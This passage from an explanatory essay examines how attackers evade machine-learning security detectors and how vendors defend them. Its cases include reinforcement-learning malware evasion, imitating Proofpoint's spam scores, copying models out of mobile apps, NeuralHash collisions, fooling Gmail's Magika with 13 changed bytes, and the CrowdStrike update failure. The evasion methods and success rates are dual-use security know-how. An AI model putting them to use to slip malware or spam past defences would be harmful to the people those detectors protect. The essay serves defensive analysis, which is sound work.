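| Remote queries with verdicts only | Whether all his changes together are enough | Every file he submits |

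Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, similarly classify attackers by whether they can see the model, its scores or only its verdicts. They assume that an attacker who sees only scores or verdicts can make unlimited attempts. That is true of an attacker who holds a sealed copy, but a vendor that answers remote queries can count, slow or refuse them.

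### The value of being unseen

Suppose one altered file in 10,000 gets past a detector, and each failed attempt online has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. The chance of making 10,000 failed attempts without an alarm is

0.99^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴

or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. The attacker might be lucky and succeed earlier, but his chance of succeeding before the first alarm is still only about 1%. On average he would set off about 100 alarms. Offline, the same search raises none, and the vendor's first chance to notice anything is when he uses the file that works.

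The result depends heavily on the alarm rate. If one failure in 10,000 raises an alarm, the chance of 10,000 unnoticed failures is about 37%, and at one in a million it is 99%. Keeping a detector on a server therefore helps only if the vendor looks for suspicious queries and can distinguish them from the ordinary malware it receives. The vendor must also do more than close the attacker's account after an alarm, because the attacker would then need about 100 accounts, which may not cost much.

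### An automated search that saw only verdicts

In 2017, Hyrum Anderson, who later published the EMBER detector with Phil Roth, presented an early automated attack. He and his colleagues wrote a program that learned by trial and error how to alter malware. It made up to ten changes to each file, chosen from a list meant to leave the malware's behaviour intact, and received only the detector's verdict. The detector was a set of decision trees the team had trained on 100,000 files.

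The trained program got 24% of a general malware collection past the detector, and 19% of a collection of one kind of adware, 12% of a ransomware collection and 10% of a collection of a virus called Virut. But choosing changes at random from the same list did almost as well, at 23%, 18%, 9% and 9%. Each test used at most 200 files, so the largest difference was about six files. The learned strategy usually needed fewer changes per file, but most of its success came from being able to keep trying.

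Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the altered files and only eight executed properly, so the evasion rates probably overstate the number of useful evasions. When they retrained the detector on the evasive ransomware, the program's success rate fell from 12% to 8%. They warned that the retrained detector may have learned to recognise traces their editing software left in the files instead of malware.

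Anderson said in his 2017 talk on the work, *Bot vs. Bot*, that training took 15 hours for 100,000 trials. At the 1% alarm rate above, the same search against a vendor's server would have raised nearly 1,000 alarms. He advised vendors to limit attackers' opportunities to study a model in isolation and to be careful about revealing scores, which make easier attacks possible.

Hiding the scores does not stop a determined attacker, however. Anderson and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on detectors of malicious PDF documents, both of which succeeded on every file tried. One used the detectors' scores, while the other used only their verdicts and made up for the missing scores by measuring how many changes it took to alter a verdict.

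### A mail filter imitated from its scores

An attacker who can't get a copy may be able to imitate the detector. He collects many inputs with the detector's outputs and trains his own model to reproduce them. He can then study the imitation offline, although an evasion that works on it may fail against the original.

Proofpoint, which sells email filtering to organisations, made its detector easier to copy by writing its scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone who collected these scores could build a "copy-cat" model and use it to write emails that score well. The entry covers versions up to 8 September 2019. Unlike the Cylance bypass, this weakness received a CVE number.

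Outsiders could see the scores because some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) told customers how to prevent this and rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said the imitated score was an intermediate result from a spam engine, and that the product did not use this score directly to block spam and did not use it at all to detect malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient.

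Scoring by recipient is the strongest of these points, because an attacker who imitates the scores for one mailbox learns less about the others. The frequent updates are harder to judge. They help only if they change the scores the attacker relied on, and Proofpoint gave no measurement of how quickly an imitation would go out of date. It said that customers could remove the scores from the headers without making the product less effective. The scores mainly let customers see the filter's decisions, so Proofpoint had given attackers useful information without needing to.

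### Models inside mobile apps

Many other companies ship their models to users. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them.

Encryption often failed to protect the rest. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, as Cylance's product did, and Sun and colleagues wrote a simple tool to copy the decrypted models from memory. They give its success rate as 66% of the protected apps in one place and 43% in another. They are clearer about the number of different models they recovered, which was 18. These were used by 347 apps, so each recovered model exposed about 19 apps on average, many from companies that may not have known they shared one. The models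 recognised faces, identity documents and bank cards, and at least one detected malware.

The survey dates from 2020, so its percentages may not describe current apps. But Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and considered their results a lower bound on what a real attacker could have taken at the time.

### NeuralHash and false matches

In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse before they reached its iCloud storage service. A neural network called NeuralHash would run on the user's device and reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint. Photos that look alike should get the same fingerprint, so Apple could look for known abuse images by comparing fingerprints.

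Apple had already shipped the network in iOS 14.3. Schneier (2021) noted in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that by 18 August someone had extracted it and someone else had produced two different images with the same fingerprint. 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against* reported that producing the images took only hours once the code was public.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, took the network from a Mac and tested it more thoroughly. They used a list of 20,580 dog photos as a harmless substitute for the database of abuse images. They then altered 10,000 unrelated photos and made about 90% of them match an entry on the list. Some of the altered photos had visible patches of colour, but most looked nearly normal. An attacker could use such images to overwhelm the people who review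 matches or to cast suspicion on an innocent person.

The researchers also changed the fingerprint of every photo they tried, using alterations that are hard to see. They counted a single changed bit as a success, a lenient test, but they also changed more than half of the fingerprint's bits for every photo. Struppek and colleagues found that ordinary edits in a picture editor altered the fingerprint too. Evasion was therefore possible without a copy of the network, but a copy let the researchers evade detection almost invisibly and aim a false match at a chosen fingerprint.

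Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version, not the final one, and that it had never meant to keep the algorithm secret. Its system would act only after 30 matches. A second, undisclosed algorithm on Apple's servers would then check the matches, and a human would review them after that. Nicholas Weaver, who had helped analyse the Witty worm, agreed that the design did not depend on secrecy and thought that false matches would only annoy the reviewers. These safeguards work well against false matches but do not prevent evasion, because a photo that avoids the first match never reaches the second check.

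Apple withdrew the plan after widespread criticism. But *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 conference paper by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. The researchers ran it on unaltered photographs of faces and found different faces with the same fingerprint after about 65,000 photographs. With a well-mixed 96-bit fingerprint, finding a match should take about 280 trillion photographs. Apple reproduced all their results. A sealed copy is enough for this method, because the researchers only ran the function many times and compared its outputs.

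### The public copy of a Gmail component

Running a service on a server does little to protect a component that the public can download. Gmail, for example, runs its slowest malware scanners on only some attachments. After a quick check for known malware, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the programs it uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly.

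*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025), a study by Google and Google DeepMind researchers, found that Gmail was running exactly the released Magika model. An attacker therefore had full access to one part of an otherwise private system. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify the type of 90% of their test files in seven common formats, without breaking the formats. A malicious file that is misidentified may go to a scanner that is not designed to recognise it.

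With Gmail's permission, they also emailed a malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another, and Gmail delivered it. They had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they had to remove its usual file extension, which makes it harder for some recipients to open. The 90% success rate therefore applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much less often evasions succeed when the attacker lacks an exact copy of the detector. They trained a substitute with the same design but a different random starting point. Evasions built on the substitute and limited to ten changed bytes fooled the original 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for evasions built on the original. When they trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, they closed most of that gap. Keeping a privately retrained version on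 the server would have made the attack more work but would not have prevented it.

### What secrecy prevents and what it delays

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. The modern form of his principle is that a system should be secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A key is short, each user can have a different one, and its owner can replace it quickly after a leak. A detector's model is usually large, slow to retrain, and the same for every customer. If the detector is effective only while its model is secret, one leak exposes all the customers.

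Microsoft's PhotoDNA shows how long secrecy can last. It dates from 2009 and, like NeuralHash, reduces images to fingerprints to find known abuse material, but it uses conventional calculations instead of a learned model. Microsoft never published the algorithm. Leaked code later let outsiders run black-box copies of it, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used one to find near-matches between unrelated images.

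In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of a function that gives the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images (*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*). With it, they could force false matches or avoid detection in close to 100% of attempts, within seconds or minutes on a laptop. Earlier attacks had taken hours on many machines and produced only near-matches. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the new attacks affect the version in use. Secrecy had delayed these attacks for about 17 years, which is a real benefit, but many platforms still relied on PhotoDNA when the secrecy ended.

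An attacker cannot read the weights of a model that stays on a server, or test it unobserved. The vendor can also replace the model for everyone at once, which makes whatever an attacker has learned less useful. But a server only delays an attacker who imitates the model from its answers or obtains leaked code. With a server-based detector, customers also need a network connection and must send their files to the vendor, whereas Cylance's detector worked on computers without internet access. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, lack the protection of a server.

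Google's fix for Magika follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely. Gmail now scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard cipher, before passing them to a network trained to work with scrambled bytes. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the method except the key. Their attack succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 512 substitute models trained on other keys and 50 changed bytes instead of 13.

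The repair works because the key stays on Google's servers. If Google put the same detector on customers' computers, the key would have to go with it, and an attacker could extract both.

### Whether real attackers use such methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for concentrating on elaborate attacks while actual attackers defeat learned detectors with simple tactics. Hyrum Anderson, the second author, also built the automated search. The paper argues that this mismatch is why people who run security systems have not prioritised defences against elaborate attacks.

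In a 2023 paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its machine-learning detector could not classify with confidence. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

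They also described Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The early layers are meant to block attackers who send large numbers of queries. The final decision draws on different layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker learns little from any single attempt.

Skill can also replace a long search. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team relied on its knowledge of phishing and needed 320 queries. If each query had carried a 1% risk of raising an alarm, the team would have had about a 4% chance of going unnoticed, which is low but far higher than the chance after 10,000 failed attempts.

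Other researchers have raised similar doubts. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves the actual risk unclear. Skylight's bypass has the same limitation, since there is no record of criminals using it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot see inside models that monitor network traffic or easily query them, so simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

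The objection is a good reason to deal with simple tricks first, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The company sent its analysts phishing pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would not have seen a page that fooled it completely, as the altered Mimikatz file fooled Cylance's product. An incident database is also incomplete, because victims rarely learn how an attacker prepared a file on his own computer. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

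A copy also helps attackers who never calculate a gradient. Skylight found its bypass by following a clue and watching the detector's scores. An attacker who knows only the old tricks can try them all on a copy and use whichever one works.

The main reply to the objection is that automation makes elaborate attacks easier. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, points out that attackers can run these methods automatically and on a large scale. Once somebody has written the software, altering another file takes little effort, and the person running the software does not need to understand the model. Nasr and colleagues argue that the elaborate method was already the easier one against Gmail, because misleading Magika took less work than disguising a document from a specialised scanner.

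No one knows how cheap these attacks must become before ordinary criminals adopt them. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time.

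## Why one alteration can work on many files, installations and products

The dispute over whether Skylight's bypass was universal was mainly about how many malicious files it could get past one detector. "Universal" could also mean that the added text worked on every customer's computer, or on other companies' antivirus programs. The bypass would work for a different reason in each case, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

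| Claim | Why it might be true | Evidence it needs | The Cylance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alteration works on many malicious files | It lowers the score of different files by similar amounts | The same alteration tested on many files | Shown, since most of 384 files passed |
| It works on every installation of a product | The installations use the same model and threshold | Tests on several versions and settings | Likely in July 2019, but less so once Cylance began to repair some editions before others |
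| It works on different products | The products share an engine, or their models learned similar things | Original and altered files tested on each product | Not tested |

### A detector that adds up points

A hypothetical detector adds points for suspicious features and subtracts one point for each harmless feature, such as a piece of text common in ordinary programs. It blocks any file that scores above zero. An attacker adds ten harmless features to a password stealer that scores 4, and it passes with a score of −6. The same ten features lower a ransomware program's score from 10 to 0, so it passes too. A third file falls only from 13 to 3, and the detector still blocks it. The detector will therefore pass any file that scored 10 or less once the ten features are added, whatever the file does.

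In such a detector,

new score = old score + sum of the weights of the added features

The last term is the same for every file, so the attacker can work out the alteration once and reuse it.

The success rate depends on the files as well as the alteration. If 84% of one collection scores ten or less but only 50% of another does, the same ten features will succeed on 84% of the first and 50% of the second. This may partly explain why Skylight and Cylance reported such different rates.

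The calculation assumes that the file has none of the ten features already and that the detector simply adds up points. A file that already has four of the features loses only six points. If the detector's designer limited the credit for harmless features to three points, no amount of added text would get a file that originally scored more than three past the detector. Decision trees and neural networks combine features in more complicated ways, so the same text can help one file more than another. Cylance's neural network did not simply add up points, but the game text still moved most files' scores sharply toward harmless, much as it would have with the simple detector.

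### "Good words" in spam

Many early spam filters did work by simple addition. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two common kinds. One of them, the naive Bayes filter, scores a message as

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

where P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and the sum runs over the words in the message. A word that is twice as common in spam as in legitimate mail raises the score by log 2. A word that is four times as common in legitimate mail lowers it by twice that amount, so it cancels two such spam words. The other kind, the maximum entropy filter, also adds up weights but sets them directly to separate spam from legitimate mail.

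Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes spam filter and a maximum entropy one on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then estimated how many "good words" a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, 112 words were enough for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy, and the spammer needed no access to either filter.

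A spammer who could send test messages needed only 29 words against a naive Bayes filter and nine against a maximum entropy filter, but finding them took more than 60,000 messages. A search that used only about 3,000 to 4,000 messages found lists of 59 and 20 words that had the same effect.

In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it gave a few words very large weights, so a single word could supply 63% of the reduction in spam score needed to get a typical blocked message through. A detector's accuracy on ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists evasion.

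When Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on spam that contained the good words, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test apparently used the same word lists as the retraining, so it shows only that a known list stops working. Spammers might still find new words, and Lowd and Meek only hoped that filters could be retrained faster than that.

### From images to programs

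Universal alterations also exist for neural networks that recognise images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single pattern, almost invisible to people, made a network misclassify most of the natural images they added it to, and that the same pattern also worked well on other networks. They attributed this to geometric correlations in the boundaries between a network's categories. Roughly, the nearest boundary lies in a similar direction from many different images, so the same small change pushes them all across it. In the points detector, the direction is exactly the same for every file.

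An attacker can add such a pattern directly to an image, because the pixels are the network's input. This is harder with malware, because the detector often works from measurements of the file, and the attacker may know which measurements would lower the score without knowing how to produce a program that has them. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes three obstacles: there is no general way to work backwards from the measurements to a program, the altered program must still run as intended, and a permitted change usually affects other measurements too. For instance, added text makes the file larger, which might raise the score again.

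In one respect, though, programs are easier to alter than images. The changes in an image attack normally have to be too small for a person to notice. Nasr and colleagues point out that people do not judge malware by its appearance, so a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to an attacker as one with ten, provided it still does its harm. This is why Skylight could add a block of unrelated game text.

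By 2021 researchers had found universal alterations for Windows malware as well. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes work by Labaca-Castro and colleagues, who searched for a short sequence of permitted changes that would let almost any malicious program evade a given detector and still work.

However, an attacker with the right software may not need a universal alteration. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes an automated method that alters each malicious program individually. It took less than two minutes on average to produce a variant that evaded a detector hardened against such attacks. People who have neither the software nor a copy of the detector can still use a universal alteration.

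### Every installation of one product

An alteration that works on the attacker's copy of a detector works on every copy with the same model and settings, but customers do not always have the same version. Cylance's customers could skip new models, for example, so several models were probably in use at once. An evasion that relies on the details of one model can fail against the next model, even if the design is the same, as Nasr and colleagues found when they retrained Magika.

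One customer's threshold setting may block an altered file that another's allows. Other layers, such as a check on the vendor's server or a monitor that watches running programs, may stop a file that the model has passed.

Products from the same vendor can give different verdicts on the same file. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues compared the desktop antivirus programs of 36 vendors with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. The test files included two sets of 60 ransomware programs, disguised so that they were new to every engine. For every vendor, the two versions gave different verdicts on some of the malware. The average disagreement was 25% on one set and 29% on the other, and for a few vendors it exceeded 90% on the first set. Connecting the desktop programs to the internet changed the results for 13 of the 36,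 which suggests that those programs consult the vendor's servers.

All 120 malicious files came from four original ransomware programs, so the exact percentages may not hold for other malware. But the study is good evidence that the same brand of antivirus can give different verdicts on the same file. An attacker who tests a file on VirusTotal may get a different verdict from the one the victim's computer would give. To predict that verdict reliably, the attacker needs the victim's version and settings, and often an internet connection, which makes the testing less secret than it would be offline.

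Even an engine with the same version number did not always give the same verdict on a file. Zhu and colleagues scanned another 14,423 files on VirusTotal every day for over a year. In about 15% of all verdict changes, the engine's version and update date had stayed the same, and the researchers had no good explanation.

### Transfer between different products

Different companies' products normally use different models. An evasion built against one model transfers if it also works against another. *Phantomware* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers optimise altered malware against one detector and then run it through a different one.

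The points detector shows why transfer is often partial. Suppose a second company's detector subtracts only half a point for each of eight of the ten added features and ignores the other two. The alteration then lowers its scores by four points instead of ten, so it works only on files that the second detector scored at four or less. The two detectors could agree on nearly all ordinary files and still differ in this way. The alteration's effect on each detector depends on how much weight that detector gives to the features the attacker changed.

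Lowd and Meek's spam filters are a real example. With a list of good words based on Reuters news articles, it took 112 words to get half the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, but 735 to get it past the maximum entropy filter. With a list based on online discussion groups, it took 257 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Both filters had learned from the same messages and measured the same features, so the differences came only from how they set their weights.

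Researchers usually suspect three causes of transfer. The first is shared training data. If two vendors train their models on the same popular programs, both models may associate the same text with harmless software. Vendors also receive much of the same malware, because VirusTotal passes on samples that few engines detect, as Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) note in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*. The second cause is shared features, since added text can only affect detectors that measure text. The third is similarity between the models, because models of the same type tend to combine features in similar ways.

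To separate these causes, *REPLICANT* (2026) varies the training period, classifier type and features one at a time, then all together. In its tests, a difference in features further slowed attacks on the detector that was already hardest to evade. It also distinguishes reusing an altered file from reusing a learned strategy for altering files. An attacker can keep adapting a reused strategy to the new detector, so a high success rate for the strategy does not mean that the files themselves transfer.

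Refining an evasion too closely against one model can make it less effective against others. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that calculates its change in a single step with methods that improve the change over many steps. The single-step changes transferred better because the repeated improvements tended to exploit peculiarities of the model used to develop them.

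The same problem appears in tests on commercial products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports on a program called AMG, which learned to get 54% of its files past a detector trained on EMBER data. The success rate fell to 11% against MalConv and to an average of about 2% against commercial products on VirusTotal. A version that made random changes got about 12% past the same products. Random changes similarly outperformed Anderson's earlier program on one malware collection, where 54 of 65 VirusTotal products flagged a typical file before any changes, 26 flagged it after the program's changes, and 16 flagged it after random changes. Most of what these programs had learned applied only to the detector they had trained against.

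Commercial products can be easy to evade even when attacks transfer to them poorly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* also describes MalwareTotal, a program that evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time when it attacked them directly. An attacker who can test files against the target product therefore has little need for transfer. Without that access, evading a research model is only weak evidence that a file will get past the target.

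The most recent figures are somewhat higher than AMG's. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested 5,029 altered files on three commercial engines installed in April 2026, and between 14% and 18% went undetected. An older attack that changes programs in a different way succeeded about as often, at 15% to 16%. The similar results could mean that both attacks exploit the same weakness, or that the engines would have missed many of these files even without the alterations.

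A tester has to scan the original files too, to tell transfer from an ordinary miss. Suppose a product misses 15 of 100 altered files. If it also missed 10 of those 15 before they were altered, the alteration accounts for only five. The tester should also try random changes of similar size, because almost any change may disrupt a signature. If random changes work as well as the designed ones, as they did for AMG and Anderson's program, the second product may not share the first model's weakness.

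### Malware that different products miss

Several detectors can miss the same malware for reasons unrelated to evasion. For example, it may be so new that no vendor has written a signature for it. Gashi and colleagues measured how often such misses coincide. Between February and August 2008, a network of decoy computers collected 1,599 malicious programs spreading on the internet. The researchers sent each one to VirusTotal every day for at least 30 days and recorded the verdicts of 32 signature engines.

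About 12% of the individual verdicts were misses. No program escaped all 32 engines, but 21 engines missed the hardest program to detect at least once. Some engines also stopped detecting malware that they had detected earlier, perhaps because the vendor had deleted a signature that caused false alarms.

The researchers then considered all 496 pairs of engines, and counted a pair as successful if either engine detected the file. Of these pairs, 91 (18%) caught the malware every time, which no single engine managed. A total of 163 pairs (33%) did better than the best single engine. Adding a second engine helped much less when both were weak. Of the 15 pairs among the six worst engines, 14 remained in the group with the highest failure rates.

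Good engines also shared some misses. In 45 of the 91 possible pairs among the 14 best engines, both engines missed the same item at least once. By a rough calculation from the published failure rates, independent misses would have produced at most about 35 such pairs, and probably fewer. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, combining the engines helped considerably, but their failures were not independent.

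These results support using a second product against ordinary malware, at least the kind that spread in 2008. About two thirds of the 1,599 files were probably disguised variants from 81 families, so the sample was less varied than 1,599 unrelated files would be. The test also covered only signature engines and did not measure false alarms, which a second engine would add. It provides little evidence about deliberate evasion, because two learned detectors that both treat the same harmless text as a sign of safety could pass the same altered file, even though engines with different signatures may catch each other's ordinary misses.

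### Products that follow one another or share an engine

Some products agree because their verdicts are not independent. In Zhu and colleagues' daily scans, 16 of the 65 engines formed five groups whose members gave nearly identical verdicts. One group contained BitDefender, GData, Emsisoft and three others. Another contained Microsoft and McAfee, although different companies made them.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that changed their verdict on a file shortly after another engine had made the same change. Several did this often, including F-Secure, which earlier researchers had treated as one of the more trustworthy engines. On Android files, however, F-Secure and some other frequent followers changed their verdicts before the rest. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that following another engine does not prove copying. Two vendors might use the same outside list of known malware,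 and one might be slower to update.

If one vendor copies another's verdicts or trains its model on them, a file that evades the first vendor's product may also evade the second's, even if the alteration would not have worked on the second vendor's own model. Once the first product starts to detect the file, the same connection helps the second detect it too. If both vendors only receive the same list, evading one vendor's model need not affect the other.

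Antivirus products are more closely connected when they license the same engine. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool that combines antivirus verdicts to identify malware families, lists licensed engines, common ownership and copying as the main known reasons why products agree. *MalDICT* (2023), which describes several malware datasets, counts 11 products that used BitDefender's engine to some degree. ZoneAlarm had used Kaspersky's engine.

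Brands that license the same engine run the same detector under different names, so an evasion that works on the engine can work on all of them without having to transfer to a different detector. It may still fail on some brands, because many of the 11 products combined BitDefender's engine with their own detection methods, and licensees may use different versions or settings. But a company that installs two brands with the same engine gets less protection than it might expect from two separate products. *ClarAVy* accounts for this overlap when it combines verdicts by counting the same answer from related products as one vote.

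## How a widely deployed detector can be protected

A vendor that ships one detector to everyone gives attackers a single target, but can also repair every copy with one update. Other defences make an evasion harder to find, or less useful once found.

### Central updating

A simple measure of how long customers remain in danger is

exposure = time from discovery to repair × installations still unrepaired

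If customers install the repair at different times, the vendor can measure total exposure by adding up the number of unrepaired machines each day. Suppose a vendor with a million installations needs three days to prepare a repair, and 90% of the machines install it immediately. The three days account for 3 million machine-days of exposure. If the other 100,000 machines take 30 days longer, they add another 3 million, doubling the total. Cylance repaired its servers within three days but still had exposed home users seven weeks later.

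The time a detector is exposed to an evasion should be measured from when an attacker discovers it. The vendor may never learn when that was if the attacker studied a copy of the detector offline.

Vendors can also lose time by tying new detection rules to new versions of the product. For example, attackers install a genuine driver (a program through which Windows controls a device) with a known flaw and use it to switch off the security software. According to Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026), attackers learn of such a flaw on the day it becomes public, but a vendor's customers may have to wait for the next product release to be protected. The security company Elastic now generates rules automatically from three public sources and sends them out without waiting for a release. It started in 2023 with 65 rules and now covers more than 800 drivers.

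A learned model takes longer to repair than a list of rules because the vendor has to retrain it and check it for new false alarms. In the meantime, the vendor can block the known alteration with a signature. But an attacker who owns the product also receives the update. He can check whether his files still pass and, if they don't, look for another alteration that works, so updates limit how long each evasion lasts but not how many he can find.

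### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Central updating can also deliver a fault to every customer. On 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, which watches computers for signs of attack, and Windows machines that loaded the update crashed. The next day Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows, as OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* recalls.

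CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs to its detection rules. The update contained rules for spotting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike had defined these rules as having 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input and went past the end of its list into other memory. Because the software was running in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error stopped the whole computer.

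CrowdStrike had tested its software, but the test rules also accepted any value for the 21st input. The program that checked updates before release assumed that all 21 inputs would be supplied. The repeated checks gave little protection because they shared a weakness, much like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. CrowdStrike points out that the rules were separate from Falcon's learned models, so the failure is evidence about updating and has little to do with machine learning.

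The web company Cloudflare had a similar accident in November 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, a small change made a configuration file for its bot-detection system grow larger than expected. The file spread across Cloudflare's network and caused its worst outage in six years.

CrowdStrike could not simply send out a repair, because machines that failed to start were unable to download it. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. About 97% of the affected machines were working again by 24 July.

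The best-known loss estimate, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), is $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of this to healthcare, $1.15 billion to finance and $0.86 billion to air travel. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. Another risk-modelling firm, CyberCube, estimated insured losses across the whole market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

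These figures come from models, not company accounts. Parametrix's total leaves out smaller companies and the knock-on effects on other businesses, so the full cost was probably higher. Delta, which is suing CrowdStrike, claims to have lost $500 million. That is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all the airlines on its list, so either Delta had unusually large losses or at least one of the figures is wrong.

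Less than 1% of Windows machines crashed, but Parametrix found that the failure disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, including all of its airlines. A product's share of all computers is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do. Software companies suffered little, and Parametrix noted that they mostly run Linux on their rented servers. This supports Geer's case for diversity, although only the Windows version of the update was faulty and a similar mistake could have occurred on Linux.

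### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added the missing check on the length of the list. It also began to release each new set of rules in stages, first to a test group and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each to look for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can now choose when and where to install the rules. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes a further safeguard, in which Falcon detects that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switches it to a safe mode.

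Staged release makes a faulty update much less dangerous but lengthens exposure to an evasion. Suppose the vendor with a million installations sends its repair to 1% of machines, to 10% a day later, to 50% the next day, and to everyone the day after. Compared with an immediate release, this adds about 2.4 million machine-days of exposure. But if the repair is faulty and the fault appears within a day, it crashes 10,000 machines instead of a million. Staged release is usually worth the delay, because most exposed machines never encounter the altered malware, while a faulty update can stop every machine that installs it. However, even a one-day delay would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

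Microsoft developed Quick Machine Recovery, a way to repair machines that cannot start. Microsoft said administrators would be able to apply fixes without going to each machine. It also said it would require security vendors to release their updates gradually, as Geller (2026) reported in Channel Dive.

The largest change is to where security products run. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) says the company released a Windows 11 platform on 17 November 2026 that lets these products monitor and block activity from outside the kernel. A product that fails there is less likely to crash Windows. Sophos planned to adopt the platform before the end of 2026 and CrowdStrike in early 2027, but CrowdStrike said it would "augment" its protection in the kernel. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* adds that vendors may keep their kernel drivers, and that a product outside the kernel can still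 freeze or apply wrong rules.

Leaving the kernel may also make a product easier to attack. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, told Geller that malware would be on the same level as the product and could try to stop it. Another specialist, Pavel Yosifovich, warned that a product outside the kernel might detect a malicious program only after the program had done harm. Both spoke months before Microsoft released the platform, which does allow products to block events, so its effect on protection is not yet known.

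### Several layers of detection

CERT/CC advises against relying on a learned detector alone. A vendor can combine one with signatures and with a monitor that watches what programs do as they run. Suppose an alteration gets 84% of malware past the learned detector, while the signatures miss half of the altered files and the monitor misses a fifth. If the misses are independent, about 8% of the altered files get past all three.

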